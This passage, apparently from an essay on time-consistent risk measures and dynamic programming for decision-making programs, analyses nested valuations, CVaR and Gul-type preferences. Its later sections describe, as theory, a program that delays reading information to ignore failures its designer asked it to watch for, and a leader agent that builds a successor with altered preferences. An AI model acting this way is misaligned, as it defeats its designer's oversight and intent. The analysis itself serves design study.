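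$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big],$$

together with two limiting cases, the average payoff and the worst payoff. This is the *entropic* family, in which γ measures aversion to risk. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that γ must also stay the same over time. CVaR is outside the family, and so is Gul's formula unless b is zero.

For an agent that folds back, evaluating lotteries only by their final probabilities amounts to accepting reduction, so the theorem leads to the same conclusion as Segal's. The original proof used an unlimited series of dates. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough, and *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) treats the problem in continuous time.

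Beiglböck and colleagues' main result is more useful to someone who wants to reject reduction. They let the value depend on both the final probabilities and how the agent learns the result over time, a property they call *adapted law invariance*. Under some technical conditions, the time-consistent valuations are then exactly the nested ones. Each step may use its own risk measure, as long as that measure depends only on the probabilities at that step. The recursive Gul agent's valuation and nested CVaR both have this form.

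The theorem is a very strong mathematical defence of nested valuation. It starts from a list of what the agent knows at each date and determines which prospects must have the same value. But it doesn't determine what belongs on that list, such as whether a program that has received the first line but not interpreted it knows the result of the first draw.

### What can a program optimise exactly?

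Most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which static objectives this method can optimise. To make the method as capable as possible, they let it store the full distribution of future returns in each state, not just one number.

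In the running example, such a program behaves like the sophisticated agent. It takes the 3,000 when it reaches the choice, so it does not carry out the plan to gamble, even though the static objective ranks that plan higher.

Marthe and colleagues prove that an objective must have two properties to rule this out. The first is a form of the independence axiom, needed because the method chooses the action in each branch independently of the others. The second is that adding a fixed reward to two prospects never reverses their ranking, needed because the method's choices don't depend on rewards already received. This second property is related to, but weaker than, the one Marinacci and colleagues derived for recursive agents facing unknown odds. For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives that qualify are the average return and the entropic family.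 Discounting also excludes the entropic objectives, unless the program changes its utility function at each step.

This matters to a designer who wants to reward a program for its total return and also wants the convenience of working backwards. It is not an objection to a nested objective, which dynamic programming optimises by construction.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the method by adding to each state a number called the *stock*, which starts at a chosen level and records the rewards received so far. The program can then optimise CVaR and many other objectives by choosing each action from the current state and stock alone. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had used the idea for CVaR in 2011. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent that works this way and trained it to reach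 specified scores in the video game Pong.

The same device works for Gul's formula. The program starts its stock at −444.4, the negative of the best plan's value, and counts any final shortfall below zero double. If it gets through the first draw, the gamble scores 111 more than the sure 3,000, so it gambles as planned. Machina's agent had to remember the odds of every draw it had survived, but this program has to store only one number. It still isn't separable, because a program that faced the same choice without a first draw would start with a different stock and take the 3,000.

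Another method records a changing level of risk aversion instead of past rewards. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail to find the best CVaR policy, however finely the possible levels are divided. Many researchers had believed that a fine enough division would guarantee finding it.

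A small example shows the error. A program judges its prospects by the average of the worst half of outcomes. A fair coin decides whether it gets 80 or has to choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0. If it takes the sure 40, the worst half of outcomes is always 40. If it gambles, the worst half is split equally between 0 and 80, which also averages 40. Choosing at random between the two options gives 40 too. But the risk-level method gives 46.7, which no policy achieves.

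The method models CVaR as an opponent who shifts probability towards bad outcomes, within limits. It lets the program choose a different action for each shift the opponent might make, but a real program has to commit to one policy first. Hau and colleagues find that the method correctly evaluates a fixed policy for CVaR and identifies the best policy for *value at risk*, which is a single percentile of the distribution. Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that track past rewards, such as Ávila Pires and colleagues'.

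### Would the agent arrange its own reading?

A program often controls when it opens a file or queries a server. If each file read or query counts as a stage, a program with Gul's preferences and b = 1 has a reason to delay them and do them together.

The program may even ignore useful information. Suppose that by reading the first line early, it could claim a refund of 70 whenever the first draw had failed, which would happen three times in four. Under its preferences, reading early and claiming the refund is worth 441.0, while waiting to read both lines at the end is worth 444.4. It therefore waits, and gives up a refund worth 52.5 on average. A designer who had asked the program to watch for failures would be unhappy with this, although the program would be following its preferences exactly.

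An agent can also avoid a stage by delegating. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a forum post, considers a leader who chooses a successor before knowing what situation the successor will face. Its theorem is that the leader must maximise expected utility if its choices depend only on the lotteries available and it always picks a successor that would act as it would. Like Hammond's theorem, this one assumes reduction in its setup.

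A recursive leader can escape the theorem only if it counts the stages in a particular way. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the successor will face the choice between 3,000 and the gamble. If the leader learns whether the choice has arisen before it learns the result, it prefers a successor that takes the 3,000, as it would itself. If it learns only the final result, it prefers a successor that gambles. So a leader with b = 1 that can arrange to learn only the final result would build a successor with b below one third rather than pass on its own preferences, even though those are consistent over time.

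### What could a designer fix by rule?

The simplest rule is to have a separate process deliver reports to the program at fixed times and to treat everything in one report as a single stage. The program could then predict its stages and couldn't merge them by waiting. The times would still be arbitrary, and the designer would have to stop the program from using assistants to read on its behalf.

A designer could also make the program less averse to risk over shorter steps. *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (2023) does this for *expectiles*, the values Gul's formula gives when utility equals money. It makes the risk level proportional to the step's length, so splitting a step in two does not change the total risk level.

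However, the total risk level is not the same as the value. If we apply the same idea to b, a program that uses b = 1 for one full step uses b = 0.5 for each of two half-steps. It then values the gamble at 444.4 in one draw but 528.9 in two, so it would pay to split the gamble into two draws. No single adjustment to b works for every gamble. Two draws with chances of 25% and 80% have the same value as a single draw with b = 1 if b is about 0.75 at each, but two draws with equal chances and the same overall probability need a b of about 0.62.

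The proportional rule also makes risk aversion disappear when steps are very short. For the random walk used earlier to test short stages, it gives −33.3 with one step but −5.0 with 100 steps. Making b proportional to the square root of the step length gives −47.6 with 100 steps and approaches −50 as the steps get shorter, so risk aversion remains. *On Dynamic Deviation Measures and Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation* (2016) uses a similar square-root adjustment for CVaR. Either rule requires the designer to choose a unit of length. If the unit is a number of operations, a more efficient program will have different preferences from a slower one that reads the same log at the same times.
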